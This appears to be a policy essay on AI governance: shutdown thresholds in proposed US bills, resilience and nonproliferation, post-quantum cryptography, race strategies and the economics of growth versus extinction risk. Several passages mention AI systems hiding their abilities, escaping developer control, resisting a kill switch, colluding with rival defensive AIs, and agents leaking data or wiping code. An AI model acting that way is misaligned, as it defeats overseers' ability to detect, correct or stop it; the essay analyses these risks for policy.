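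In October, Politico published a bill that Anthropic had circulated in Congress. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that, to halt a model, the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge. The model would have to pose a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, through a biological weapon, a cyberattack or escape from its developer's control. Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) objects that this threshold is too high, though the FRONTIER Act uses the same two figures. Anthropic's draft differs more in requiring a judge and in covering fewer dangers. The FRONTIER Act also covers chemical and nuclear weapons, and crimes such as theft or extortion by AI acting without human oversight.

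The word "imminent" is a serious weakness in both bills if the danger is loss of control, because an AI system that hides its abilities may give no sign of imminent danger until it is too late to act. Anthropic's draft also makes the government prove its case with information that the developer mostly holds, the reverse of what Weeramantry recommended. Independent evaluators would reduce this problem by reporting any imminent risk to the Commerce Department within 72 hours of completing an assessment, as the draft would require. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* reports that Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, has since described the aim as letting a court block a model with dangerous capabilities and insufficient safeguards. Those conditions would be much easier to prove than an imminent catastrophe, and a bill that used them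 as its standard would be more precautionary.

Anthropic has an interest in limiting the government's power to shut down its models, and in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, Mowshowitz argues that the company put this interest ahead of safety. The same post quotes Charlie Bullock, who co-wrote *Radical Optionality*. He considers the draft weaker than the FRONTIER Act but sees a possible reason for the limits, since a president who disliked a particular AI company could easily abuse emergency powers. Anthropic has some grounds for that worry, since the Trump administration barred it from the Pentagon in February and forced it to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks in June. A law could let the government suspend a model for two weeks while a judge decides, which would keep a dangerous model out of use during the case and limit how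 long a hostile president could keep a safe one off the market.

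## Resilience to harms that are not prevented

Bans, licences and triggers aim to stop a dangerous AI system before it does harm, and some of them will fail. *Resilience* is a society's capacity to absorb, limit and recover from harm. It differs from robustness, which is a property of a policy, and from adaptation, which is a change of policy. A hospital is resilient if, after criminals use AI to lock its computers, its staff can keep treating patients using paper records and restore the computers from backups within days.

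In *Resilience*, Marchant and Stevens (2017) distinguish limiting the extent of a harm from recovering from it quickly. For example, a power company can reduce the number of homes that lose electricity in a storm or reconnect them sooner. If 100,000 homes would otherwise lose power for ten days, the loss is a million home-days. Halving either the number of homes or the time saves 500,000 home-days. Doing both saves 750,000, so each measure saves less once the other is in place.

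### Four ways to govern a new technology

Marchant and Stevens compare resilience with three older approaches. The table includes the example they give for each.

| | Lets the technology go ahead | Holds the technology back |
|---|---|---|
| Before harm occurs | Risk analysis (a new chemical) | Precaution (altering a flu virus to make it more contagious) |
| After harm occurs | Resilience (AI) | Liability (a self-driving car accident) |

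Under risk analysis, regulators estimate a risk from data and reduce it to an acceptable level. The estimate can depend heavily on their assumptions. For dioxins and furans, which are toxic pollutants, different assumptions applied to the same experiments have produced estimates that differ by a factor of 1,600. Precaution doesn't require an estimate, but it usually ignores the harm of going without the technology. Liability makes whoever caused a harm pay for it, which requires the victim to prove who that was. Someone with lung damage from carbon nanotubes might have to prove which of many manufacturers was responsible, decades after breathing in the nanotubes and without any studies of people to rely on.

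A government that relies on resilience lets the technology go ahead and prepares to limit the damage. It can monitor products after release, pass laws that expire unless legislators renew them, stockpile supplies, and require backup systems or kill switches. These measures don't require anyone to predict the particular harm, which is useful when nobody can list the possible outcomes. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor point out that the harm some chatbots do by flattering their users surprised most observers, while the widely predicted use of AI to manipulate elections did not materialise.

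Marchant and Stevens assigned AI to resilience because they considered the danger from superintelligence "diffuse and distant". But they accept that the case for precaution is much stronger when the likely risks are serious and irreversible, which is why they recommend it for altered flu viruses. By that reasoning, precaution should also cover an AI system that could help amateurs alter such a virus. The danger looks less distant now that the expert panel of spring 2026 has given roughly a 20% chance of AGI by 2039. A kill switch may not help, since it works only if the system cannot resist it and nobody else has a copy of the system.

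### One chokepoint or many defences

Narayanan and Kapoor agree with Marchant and Stevens that governments cannot easily determine AI's risks in advance, and they make resilience their main strategy against catastrophe. They reject *nonproliferation*, which limits who can have powerful AI through measures such as export controls on chips, licences to build models or a ban on publishing model weights.

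Narayanan and Kapoor developed the argument in a May 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, a research centre at Columbia University. They were responding to the journalist Derek Thompson, who thinks that AI's unpredictable abilities justify extraordinary restrictions on what companies may sell. They object that nonproliferation relies on a single chokepoint. Countries could partly enforce it for nuclear weapons because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to obtain. Even then, it took decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation. The methods for building AI are widely known, and one advance that made training much cheaper could remove the chokepoint. A society that had neglected its other defences would then suffer more.

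Advanced chips are also a physical bottleneck. But as algorithms improve, a limit on computing power has to cover research too, as it does in the treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues.

Resilience spreads defences across society. An attacker who learns from an AI system how to make a biological weapon still has to buy materials, use specialised equipment and acquire practical skills that are hard to learn from instructions. Governments can screen orders for synthetic DNA, track dangerous materials and ask trusted experts to look for gaps. These measures also work against attackers who don't use AI.

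A chokepoint might stop 90% of attackers, while four separate defences that each stop half of those who reach them would together stop about 94%. If the chokepoint fails, it stops nobody, but if one of the four defences fails, the other three still stop 87.5%. This assumes that the defences fail independently, and an AI system that could both design a weapon and deceive its suppliers might defeat several at once. Using the chokepoint and all four defences would let through only about 0.6% of attackers, so on these figures alone, having both is better.

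With limited exceptions, Narayanan and Kapoor oppose combining nonproliferation with other defences because they think it weakens those defences. If most products rely on a few models, one flaw can affect them all, much as computer worms exploited the dominance of Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. Nonproliferation would also leave fewer researchers with the deep access to models that safety work needs.

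The AI Futures Project doubts that governments can respond faster when AI is more widely spread. It asks whether a state could more easily tighten sanctions on terrorists with a few large banks or with thousands of cryptocurrencies. It also notes that most real proposals restrict large companies or bind states by treaty, often with exemptions for open-source projects. Such rules might reduce the concentration of power that worries Narayanan and Kapoor.

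### Whether "no regret" measures are free

Narayanan and Kapoor sort resilience measures into four groups.

| Group | Examples |
|---|---|
| Strengthening society in general | A free press, fair labour markets |
| Building the capacity to respond | Research on AI risks, technical experts in government, transparency rules |
| Defences meant to help in any future | Early warning systems, incident reports, protection for whistleblowers, incentives for defenders to adopt AI |
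| Measures that could make a superintelligence harder to control | Open model releases, wide access to AI for defence, several competing regulators |

They call the measures in the top three groups "no regret" policies because they expect these measures to help whatever happens with AI. Taken literally, the term means that a government is never worse off for adopting them.

The claim can be tested with the earlier payoffs for Permit, which are 10, 100 and −80 in the ordinary, controllable and dangerous futures. If a defence programme costs 2 points and reduces the loss in the dangerous future by 30, the payoffs become 8, 98 and −52. The government then regrets the programme in both harmless futures, and the programme is worthwhile on average only if the probability of the dangerous future is above about 7%. But if the same defences also add 3 points in every future by preventing ordinary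 crime, the payoffs are 11, 101 and −49, and the government is better off in all three futures than without the programme.

A measure is therefore free of regret only if its everyday benefits cover its cost. Better security for hospital computers probably qualifies, because criminals already attack hospitals. An early-warning system for self-improving AI is closer to insurance, which can be worth buying even if the buyer never needs it.

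Some of these measures could also do harm. Defenders who adopt AI may have to give it access to hospital and power grid networks. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, by Brian Jackson of RAND (2026), lists cases in which AI agents leaked sensitive information and wiped companies' code. It also cites a survey of companies already using AI, in which only one in five had a mature system for governing autonomous agents.

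Opponents do agree on some measures in the top three groups. The AI Futures Project expects far more dangerous AI than Narayanan and Kapoor do but, like them, it supports transparency rules, incident reporting, whistleblower protection and international cooperation.

The main dispute is over the fourth group. Narayanan and Kapoor advise governments to pursue these measures cautiously and be ready to change course if AI develops differently than they expect. That readiness helps with measures a government can reverse, such as having several competing regulators, which it can merge again. It gives little protection against an open release that proves to be a mistake, because a government cannot recall a model whose weights anyone can copy.

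### Two strategies for living with a race

Many officials resist restrictions on AI because they fear that a rival state will reach AGI first. Two RAND papers from 2026 suggest ways to make that outcome less damaging. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) draw on the Cold War, when submarines that could survive a surprise attack helped stabilise the nuclear rivalry by making such an attack much less attractive. They want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter a rival's AI-enabled weapons. Their strategy does not aim to win the race or to slow AI progress.

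Eric Schmidt, Dan Hendrycks and Alexandr Wang have proposed a strategy called MAIM, in which great powers would threaten to attack each other's AI projects to deter any of them from seeking dominance through AI. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* rejects such threats and recommends mutual restraint, assurance and resilience.

Resilience can reduce the pressure to race even without an agreement. Suppose rushing raises a state's chance of being first from 50% to 80% but adds a 10% chance of an accident with a loss of 100 points, which is an average loss of 10. If coming second would mean a loss of 60 points, rushing avoids an average loss of 18, so the state rushes. If better defences reduce the loss from coming second to 30 points, rushing avoids an average loss of only 9, so the state does better not to rush.

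Jackson is more concerned with accidents than war. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some accidents are inevitable in complex systems with tightly connected parts, because nobody can foresee how failures will interact. Jackson expects AI agents to make such accidents common, with costs ranging from millions to billions of dollars. He therefore argues that countries should compete for the benefits left after these costs. A country that adopts advanced AI two years before another may still fall behind. If each gains 10 points a year from AI, but accidents cost the leader 5 points a year and the follower 2, the follower overtakes the leader five years and four months after the leader adopts AI.

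Both strategies work only if the leader's advantage is limited. If the first state to reach AGI could disarm the others, they could not hold out until its lead ended. Jackson's argument concerns futures between extreme abundance and extinction, and it would fail if an early lead allowed a country to grow ever faster than its rivals.

### A defence built before the threat

The encryption that protects much of the internet relies on mathematical problems that ordinary computers cannot solve in any useful time. A sufficiently powerful quantum computer could solve some of them. Nobody has built one yet, but the US standards agency NIST has already published post-quantum standards, which rely on different mathematics.

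Organisations can't safely wait for the quantum computer to exist before replacing their encryption. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NSA Calls for “Immediate” Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, the US National Security Agency (NSA) says that attackers are already collecting encrypted data to read later. If an organisation needs seven years to replace its encryption and its data must stay secret for ten, a quantum computer built at any time in the next 17 years could expose that data. Britain's cybersecurity agency asked large organisations to have a plan by 2028 and finish the switch by 2035.

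Anthropic and OpenAI reported in a joint statement on 5 December (Anthropic, 2026) that their researchers had separately found flaws in some of the cryptography protecting the internet while testing unreleased AI models. The flaws do not affect the post-quantum standards. Both companies moved the replacement of their own encryption forward from several years away to the first half of 2027. They could do this because others had already spent years preparing a defence against quantum computers.

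The new mathematics may have flaws too. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) describes an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a post-quantum digital signature scheme. On 30 November the company disclosed a theoretical quantum attack on the mathematics behind two of the US standards, although experts say it falls far short of breaking either, according to MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems*. The NSA therefore wants sensitive systems to have *cryptographic agility*, the ability to replace an algorithm quickly. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, calls agility a better measure of readiness than faith in any single algorithm.

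The timing was partly luck. Willison (2026) quotes the cryptographer Matthew Green, who thought in July that there could hardly have been a better time for AI to become good at codebreaking, because the world was already replacing its cryptographic algorithms.

Replacing encryption prevents harm instead of repairing it, but it fits Narayanan and Kapoor's broader idea of resilience, which includes making harm less likely after a shock such as a sudden rise in attackers' abilities. New encryption cannot protect data that spies have already copied under encryption they can break. Anthropic and OpenAI also restricted access to their findings and withheld their methods while others upgraded. Limiting access to a dangerous capability gave defenders time, so nonproliferation and resilience supported each other here.

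### Harms that leave nobody to recover

Resilience depends on people surviving a harm and learning from it. The AI Futures Project wants to prepare for a world where "we get exactly one chance to handle the biggest risk of all". It borrows a computer security joke that a good password stops ordinary criminals but not Mossad, the Israeli intelligence service, and compares a hostile superintelligence to Mossad. Using AI for defence would not help if the defenders' systems also had goals of their own. In the group's worst scenario, American and Chinese systems that are supposed to defend against each other strike a deal instead.

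In their guide, Narayanan and Kapoor respond that many limits on an AI system's power lie outside the system, so it cannot remove them by improving its own design. They think people can control AI without first giving it the right goals, and that doing so may not be very hard. They also say that if their view is wrong, it is more likely to be completely wrong than slightly wrong, which is a good reason not to rely on it alone.

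Resilience can still be worthwhile for someone who fears the worst. In the example above, the defence programme lost 2 points and saved 30 in the dangerous future. If the probability of danger is one in three and the programme helps only when society can recover, its expected benefit at least matches the 2 points lost as long as recovery is possible in at least a fifth of dangerous futures. Prevention is needed for the futures in which society cannot recover.

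### Who pays, and how much time defenders have

Defences often protect people who did not pay for them. A water company could spend $3 million on security that would save the company $2 million and its customers $5 million. Society would gain $4 million overall, but the company would lose $1 million, so it has no commercial reason to act. Jackson's argument that resilience gives companies an advantage applies only to the savings they keep.

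Governments could pay the difference, but Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that governments have neglected this work. Schools, hospitals, power grids and small public agencies remain poorly defended, and Narayanan and Kapoor consider industry efforts such as Project Glasswing and OpenAI's cybersecurity grants important but insufficient. In the United States, a president can act alone to restrict AI companies, while resilience needs money from Congress and cooperation among many agencies. This is a serious weakness in their strategy, which depends on the government becoming better at tasks it has long done badly.

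Defenders may also have little time. In August, leading AI companies and others signed a letter predicting more numerous and complicated AI attacks in the coming months and urging organisations to use the "defenders' window" to repair old weaknesses, according to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge Cyber Defense Action as AI Models Improve* (2026). Against many attackers, that window lasts until open-weight models, which anyone can download, match the best closed ones.

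In May, Narayanan and Kapoor estimated that the best models were at most a few months ahead of publicly available ones. Their estimate covers AI abilities in general, so the gap in the ability to break into computer networks may be shorter or longer.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a short gap between closed and open-weight models makes restrictions less useful and defences more urgent, but also leaves less time to build the defences. If closed models can find a flaw six months before open-weight models can, and a hospital takes 14 months to fix it, the hospital is exposed for eight months. Fixing the flaw in ten months would halve that exposure, and so would extending the gap to ten months. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that testing models before release could give defenders more time. But they think rival states can match the best models within months, so the United States probably cannot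 extend the gap much on its own, though it can help its hospitals make repairs faster.

The number of attacks is a poor measure of whether defences are keeping pace, because a quiet year may only mean that few people tried. A better test would be to use each new open-weight model to attack a sample of hospitals, water companies and local governments, with their permission. Testers would record how many they broke into, how long each took to recover and how long the flaws took to fix. Defences would be keeping pace if stronger models did not break in more often and most repairs took less time than the gap between releases. In biology, authorised testers could order dangerous DNA sequences and count how many suppliers agreed to fill the order. If the results worsened from one model to the next, governments would have grounds to spend more on repairs and to seek an agreement with other states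 on delaying open releases.

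## Economic growth as a fixed aim

Governments rely on economic growth to pay for defences against AI, safety research, health care and pensions. Many people regard growth as a sound aim whatever else is uncertain. Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University, defends a version of this view in *Stubborn Attachments* (2018). He argues that a society should hold firmly to only two things, sustainable economic growth and absolute human rights.

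### Cowen's argument

Cowen summarises the book in *The Case for the Longer Term*, an essay for Cato Unbound. Almost every policy makes some people better off and others worse off, and economists have no agreed way to weigh the gains against the losses. Cowen thinks the comparison becomes easy when the difference in wealth is very large, because life in a much richer society is better for virtually everyone. Denmark today, for example, is a better place to live than Burkina Faso or the Denmark of 1930. In Conversations with Tyler's *Rob Wiblin interviews Tyler on Stubborn Attachments* (2018), he adds that people's migration choices support this judgement. He has in mind living standards that differ by a factor of three to five.

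Small differences in growth rates produce large gaps in income over time because growth compounds. If annual growth is two percentage points higher, income after 55.5 years is about three times what it would otherwise have been, because 1.02 to the power of 55.5 is about 3. If the United States had grown one percentage point a year more slowly between 1870 and 1990, Americans in 1990 would have had Mexico's standard of living.

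Gains that take decades to build up matter little to someone who discounts the future heavily. At a discount rate of 5% a year, the lives of eight billion people 500 years from now count for less than one life today. Cowen finds such results absurd. He says that a company may discount its future cash flows, but that a person's well-being does not matter less because that person lives later.

The philosopher Agnes Callard objected that nobody knows how to help people so far in the future. She compared the task to choosing a gift for a teenager one last met as a toddler. Cowen accepts that it is hard to plan a specific benefit even 37 years ahead. He proposes investing instead in good institutions, norms and rules, which are likely to help in a wide variety of futures. Rights limit what a government may do in pursuit of growth.

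Cowen favours a largely capitalist economy in which the government supplies public goods such as environmental protection. He supports redistribution that raises growth, such as programmes against malnutrition, and opposes it to the extent that it lowers growth. Joshua Kim of Dartmouth College replied that even slow growth would raise American output per person from about $60,000 in 2019 to about $90,000 in 2050. Kim asked why people should not share more of today's wealth if their grandchildren will be much richer anyway. Cowen answered that wise spending on education also raises growth, so the two aims conflict less than Kim thought. This answer works less well for pensions, and Cowen would spend much less on the elderly and much more on the young.

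### Why growth looks like a robust aim

Cowen's case for economic growth is a robustness argument, although he does not call it one. It does not depend on agreement about values, because he thinks people who care most about health, art, discovery or kinder workplaces can all have more of what they want in a richer society. It also does not depend on agreement about how the world works, because good institutions help in many possible worlds. He is modest about particular policies too. An economist may favour a policy with only a 2% chance of being the best one, because each alternative has a 1% chance, and should not be dogmatic about it.

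But an aim can be robust even if the policies for pursuing it are not. Cowen also maximises instead of satisficing, since he wants the highest sustainable rate of growth. Maximising a single measure is dangerous if the measure can differ from what people care about, so a lot depends on what he means by "sustainable" and "wealth".

Suppose one country grows by 3% a year but has a 1% chance each year of permanent collapse. Another grows by 2% with a 0.1% chance. The first country has a 13% chance of lasting 200 years, and would then be 369 times as rich as it is today. The second has an 82% chance and would be 52 times as rich. If collapse counts as zero output, average output after 200 years is 49 times today's level in the first country and 43 times in the second. A planner who maximised average output would therefore choose the first country's path, despite its 87% chance of collapse. Cowen's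 requirement that growth be sustainable rules this out, and he ranks the stability of civilisation alongside growth and the environment as a central political question.

Cowen also adjusts gross domestic product (GDP), the usual measure of a country's output, for leisure, environmental sustainability and social conditions that it misses. If AI lets a lawyer do the same work in half the hours for the same pay, GDP is unchanged but the lawyer is wealthier in Cowen's sense. In an AI economy, statisticians would have to distinguish leisure that people choose from unemployment, because people who lose their jobs also have more free time.

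Cowen thinks the weakest point of his argument is the possibility that progress eventually reverses, since there would then be no lasting benefits to pursue. His views on AI expose another weakness. In *Human Life in a Post-AGI World* (Cowen, 2026), a July talk at Google DeepMind, he predicted that people would have to rebuild essentially all human institutions. He was unsure how well they would do it, and said he would "run away screaming" if Americans had to rewrite their constitution today. In his argument, institutions are supposed to be useful in many futures. If AI makes most of them obsolete, a government can still invest in general strengths such as honest courts and competent officials, but it has less reason to expect that today's rules will serve people decades from now.

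### Who gains when machines do the work

Every rich society in Cowen's comparisons needed its people's labour to become rich. Companies had to pay for that labour, and much of the growth therefore reached ordinary households as wages. AI could break the link between growth and wages. *Labour's share* is the fraction of output that workers are paid, and the rest goes to the owners of capital, such as machines, buildings and software.

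Suppose output is 100 and labour's share is 60%, so workers receive 60 and owners 40. AI then raises output tenfold, to 1,000, while labour's share falls to 3%. Workers' income falls to 30 and owners' income rises to 970. Workers would gain only if labour's share stayed above 6%. A transfer of only 3.1% of the owners' income would restore the workers' old income. But in this case, Cowen's premise that a much richer society is better for virtually everyone would be true only if the government made such a transfer or most workers owned enough capital.

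*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) models all work as small tasks that differ in how much computation a machine needs to do them. As computing improves, machines can do more of the tasks. In the model, wages rise at first, because people specialise in the remaining tasks and produce more with the machines' help. Wages later fall, because too many people compete for too few tasks. Wages also depend on how fast companies build machines, since more machines make the remaining human work more valuable. When machines can do everything, a worker earns only what a machine doing the same work would earn.

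Their simulations begin with labour's share at 66%. If a constant, small fraction of the remaining tasks moves to machines each year, output grows by about 2% a year and wages keep rising. If machines can do all tasks within 20 years, growth reaches 18% a year, which doubles output about every four years, but wages collapse before automation is complete. If full automation takes only five years, wages collapse after about three. With the paper's starting values, wages fall from about 1.4 to 0.5, or by nearly two-thirds. In another scenario, a burst of automation makes wages collapse, but machines still cannot do some tasks. Wages begin to recover around the ninth year, once companies have built enough machines to make labour scarce again.

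In this model, everyone belongs to one household that owns all the capital, so people are richer overall even when wages collapse. Real households own very different amounts of capital. With the same starting values, a household gains immediately from full automation only if it owns more than about 58% of the average, and many own far less.

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, reaches a less severe result for wages. He distinguishes *bottleneck* work, which is essential for economic growth, from *supplementary* work, which is not. In his model, AGI takes over all the bottleneck work and may leave some supplementary work to people. Wages then settle at the cost of the computing power needed to replace a worker, and labour's share of income tends towards zero. Average wages are higher than before AGI but no longer rise as the economy grows, so workers fall ever further behind the owners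 of computers.

According to Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), labour's share falls towards zero in every standard model of growth once automation goes far enough. These models share the assumption that machines can eventually do whatever the economy needs. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) instead supposes that one essential kind of physical work remains beyond machines. It uses a standard formula in which physical and mental work each account for a fixed share of output, so labour keeps the physical share. If labour starts with 60% of an output of 100 and ends with 30% of an output of 1,000, total pay rises from 60 to 300. This result depends on robots never learning to do the physical work.

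People may also choose to reserve some jobs for humans. Korinek and Suh, who give priests and judges as examples, find that enough such jobs could keep wages rising even when machines could do everything. But in their model, if production needs something in fixed supply, such as minerals, companies eventually stop adding machines. Wages then stop rising and fall, even if some tasks always remain for people.

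New jobs might not last either. Cowen expects gathering data for AI to become one of the largest sources of employment, but in *Data-Driven Automation* (2026), such data eventually holds wages down. When the economy needs many kinds of work together, it shifts toward work for which AI lacks data, which may help wages for a while. But that work produces the missing data, AI learns to do the work, and wages stagnate in the long run.

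### Growth, pay and labour's share in 2026

American data show labour's share of output falling while wages still rise. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), labour's share of business output outside farming was 53.0% in the third quarter, the lowest since the series began in 1947. Output per hour was 2.1% higher than a year earlier, and hourly pay after inflation was 1.0% higher. GDP grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the same quarter, according to RTTNews' *U.S. GDP Surges Much More Than Previously Estimated In Q3* (2026), but a single quarter is weak evidence of the trend.

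AI may not be the main cause of the fall in US workers' share of GDP. Daily Sabah's *US workers' share of GDP slides to fresh record low* (2026) notes that the share has been falling for decades, partly because trade unions weakened and manufacturers moved well-paid jobs abroad.

A fall in labour's share of income is also not always bad for workers. Autor and Kausik (2026), in *Resolving the automation paradox*, prove that in a competitive economy wages peak at a certain labour share. Above that level, further automation lowers the share but raises wages. They estimate that the share is above it in all 12 industrialised countries they studied, and that its fall accounted for 16% of the growth in American real wages between 1954 and 2019. This is good evidence that the record low of 2026 is not by itself a cause for alarm. It is much less reassuring about a share of 3%, because below the level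 where wages peak, further automation lowers them.

Cowen does not expect such an economy soon. *Top economist Tyler Cowen on the biggest problem of the AI age* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports his forecast that AI will raise American growth from 2% to 2.5% a year. He thinks that 40 to 50% of the economy, including government, health care and universities, will adjust very slowly. He expects AI to change most jobs without causing mass unemployment, and he expects lawyers, consultants and other highly credentialed professionals to lose the most. At DeepMind, he predicted that AI would spread faster than electricity did, but not within a year or two.

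After 55.5 years, an extra half point of growth would make people about 31% richer than they would otherwise be. If AI raised growth from 2% to 4%, they would be almost three times as rich. If Cowen's forecast is right, growth remains a good guide to how well people are doing, because companies will still need workers. But the forecast depends on institutions slowing AI down, and supporters of faster growth often want to remove those obstacles. A government cannot assume both that AI will make the country much richer and that slow adoption will protect wages.

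### Growth against the risk of extinction

Even if everyone shared the gains, AI might endanger the future that growth is supposed to improve. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) asks how much risk of extinction a society should accept for faster growth. In his simplest model, people choose how many years, *T*, to use a powerful AI system. While they use it, consumption per person grows at a rate *g*, and each year carries a risk *δ* that everyone dies. The chance of survival is therefore e^(−*δT*), and survivors consume e^(*gT*) times as much as before.

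Jones measures the value of a year of life, *v*, in years of consumption. An American might value a year of life at $250,000 and consume $40,000 a year, which makes *v* about six. Jones first assumes *log utility*, under which every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to well-being. On a scale where well-being today is *v* and death is 0, well-being after *T* years of AI is *v* + *gT*. Average well-being, including the chance of extinction, is e^(−*δT*) × (*v* + *gT*).

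Another year of AI adds *g* to well-being but risks losing all of it with probability *δ*, a cost of *δ* × (*v* + *gT*). People should stop when the cost equals the gain, which happens at

*T* = 1/*δ* − *v*/*g*.

If the yearly risk is 1%, growth is 10% and *v* is 6, then *T* = 100 − 60 = 40 years. By then, consumption is 55 times as high as today and the chance of survival is 67%, the same figures Jones reports. Society would accept a one-in-three chance of extinction in exchange for that increase in consumption.

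If the yearly risk is 2%, however, the formula gives 50 − 60, which is negative, so people should not use the AI at all. They should use it only if the risk is below *g*/*v*, or 1.7% a year. If AI adds only the half point of growth that Cowen expects, this threshold falls to about 0.08% a year, or one in 1,200. Jones calls his risk figures "completely made up", and his model is most useful for showing how much the advice depends on them.

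The gain from the 40-year gamble is also smaller than one might expect from a 55-fold rise in consumption. Average well-being rises from 6 to 6.7, about as much as it would if a safe technology doubled people's consumption.

Log utility probably overstates how much very rich people gain from becoming richer still. The parameter γ measures how fast extra consumption loses value, and it is 1 for log utility. If γ is 2, well-being in Jones's model is 7 − 1/*c*, where *c* is consumption as a multiple of today's. Well-being is then 6 today, 6.5 if consumption doubles, and never more than 7. If AI carries a 1% yearly risk of extinction, the best choice in this case is to use it for 4.5 years, which makes people 57% richer at a total extinction risk of 4%. If γ is 3, the best choice is 2.4 years, with a total risk of 2%.

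A second model treats the danger as a single risk that people take when they adopt AI. It assumes that without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. The table gives the highest risk of extinction worth accepting for different benefits.

| Value of γ | 10% growth | 10% growth, death rate halved | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption, death rate halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
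| 1.01 (almost log utility) | 35.0% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

When γ is 2 or 3, longer lives justify far more risk than any amount of extra consumption, because extra years of life do not lose value the way extra goods do. Halving the death rate doubles life expectancy to 200 years in this model. The strongest economic case for taking risks with AI therefore rests on medicine, whose benefits GDP measures poorly.

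Cowen's view that future well-being should count fully strengthens the case for caution if AI brings only wealth. When Jones gives the future more weight, the acceptable risk for infinite consumption falls from 7.1% to 3.1% with γ at 2, and it approaches zero as discounting disappears. If AI also halves the death rate, the acceptable risk instead rises to about 91%, partly because the model keeps the birth rate fixed, so longer lives make the population grow faster forever. In another example, where the number of births each year is constant and lifespans double, a planner who adds up everyone's well-being would accept a risk of up to 50%.

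Such high figures assume that people must take the gamble now or never. Jones acknowledges that safety research may reduce the risk and that it may be best to wait until it does. Tom Houlden's post *'The AI Dilemma'* extends the model and considers pauses. After Houlden corrected an error in its code in 2025, a pause was the best choice in some cases.

Delaying AI can be worthwhile if it makes extinction less likely. Cowen guesses that humanity will last for centuries but not for 50,000 years. Suppose it lasts 500 years and AI raises well-being from 6 to 10 on the scale above. A delay that reduces the risk of extinction by one percentage point gains 1% × 500 × 10 = 50 points. Each year of delay loses 10 − 6 = 4 points, so a delay of up to 12 years would be worthwhile. This calculation leaves out the people who would die while waiting for better medicine, whose deaths are central to Bostrom's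 calculations.

The argument from compounding is also weaker against a short pause than against a permanent slowdown. If an economy growing by 10% a year pauses for two years, people are 17% poorer at every later date than they would have been. If growth instead falls permanently from 10% to 9%, they are 37% poorer after 50 years and the gap keeps widening.

Jones also treats the certain death of one person in ten as equivalent to a 10% chance that everyone dies. If extinction is worse, as many people think, the acceptable risks would be lower. *The Economics of p(doom)* notes that economists estimate γ from individuals' choices about their own money, and that humanity may have good reason to be more careful with its survival.

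### The post-growth critique

Some economists reject growth as an aim for rich countries altogether. O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) apply this *post-growth* view to AI in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*. They argue that economic activity is closely tied to energy and material use, that extra income does little for well-being once people's needs are met, and that growth in rich countries has been slowing anyway. Humanity already exceeds seven of nine *planetary boundaries*, which are estimates of how much pressure the Earth can safely bear in areas such as climate, water use and nutrient pollution.

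O'Neill and colleagues think explosive growth could outweigh any savings from better technology. If AI halved the energy needed for each unit of output while output rose tenfold, total energy use would rise fivefold. They therefore propose caps on resource use, including limits on data centres' energy use, and taxes on environmental damage.

They also analysed how exposed 417 occupations are to automation. In estimates from 2013, the jobs easiest to automate were those that people found least satisfying. In estimates from 2023, this relationship weakened or reversed, because AI can now do parts of the work of teachers, therapists and executives. If people value such work for its own sake, GDP can rise while something they care about disappears. But exposure does not show that anyone has lost these jobs.

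Their most ambitious claim is that an economy built for endless growth will produce AI with the same goal, which might then treat people as resources for its own expansion. They do not show that developers train AI systems to maximise growth, and a system could acquire dangerous goals in any economy. A more convincing version is that competing for profit gives companies a reason to hurry, as Anthropic's decision to drop its commitment to pause illustrates. Converting AI companies into non-profits, as O'Neill and colleagues suggest, would reduce that pressure, but it would not stop governments from racing for military advantage.

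Defenders of growth reply that it pays for safety and welfare. Jones cites a 2020 paper by Leopold Aschenbrenner suggesting that humanity may be in a "time of perils", advanced enough to create great dangers but not yet rich enough to spend what it should on preventing them. On this view, slower growth prolongs that period. The argument is persuasive for dangers that already exist, such as nuclear war. It is much weaker for AI if the same technology creates both the wealth and the danger, because the wealth may arrive too late. A government could spend more on safety research now without waiting for AI to make the country richer.

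Cowen also disputes the claim that income stops mattering. Within a country, richer people report being much happier. Comparisons between countries show a weaker link, which he attributes to differences in expectations. Kenyans, for example, are used to a lower standard of health care and have told pollsters that they are fairly satisfied with it. Surveys also leave out people who died for lack of a medicine that a richer society would have had. But people who are richer than their neighbours also have higher status, so comparisons within a country do not show how much everyone gains when all incomes rise together. The argument about medicine is stronger, and fits Jones's finding that longer lives matter more than extra consumption.

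Both sides need money for what they want. O'Neill and colleagues would use the gains from AI to pay for a *job guarantee*, under which the state funds useful work such as teaching, mental health support and restoring the environment. Whether growth provides the money depends on what a government taxes. In the earlier example, a government that taxes only wages, at 25%, collects 15 before AI and 7.5 afterwards, although output has risen tenfold. If it also taxes owners' income at 15%, it collects 21 before and 153 afterwards.

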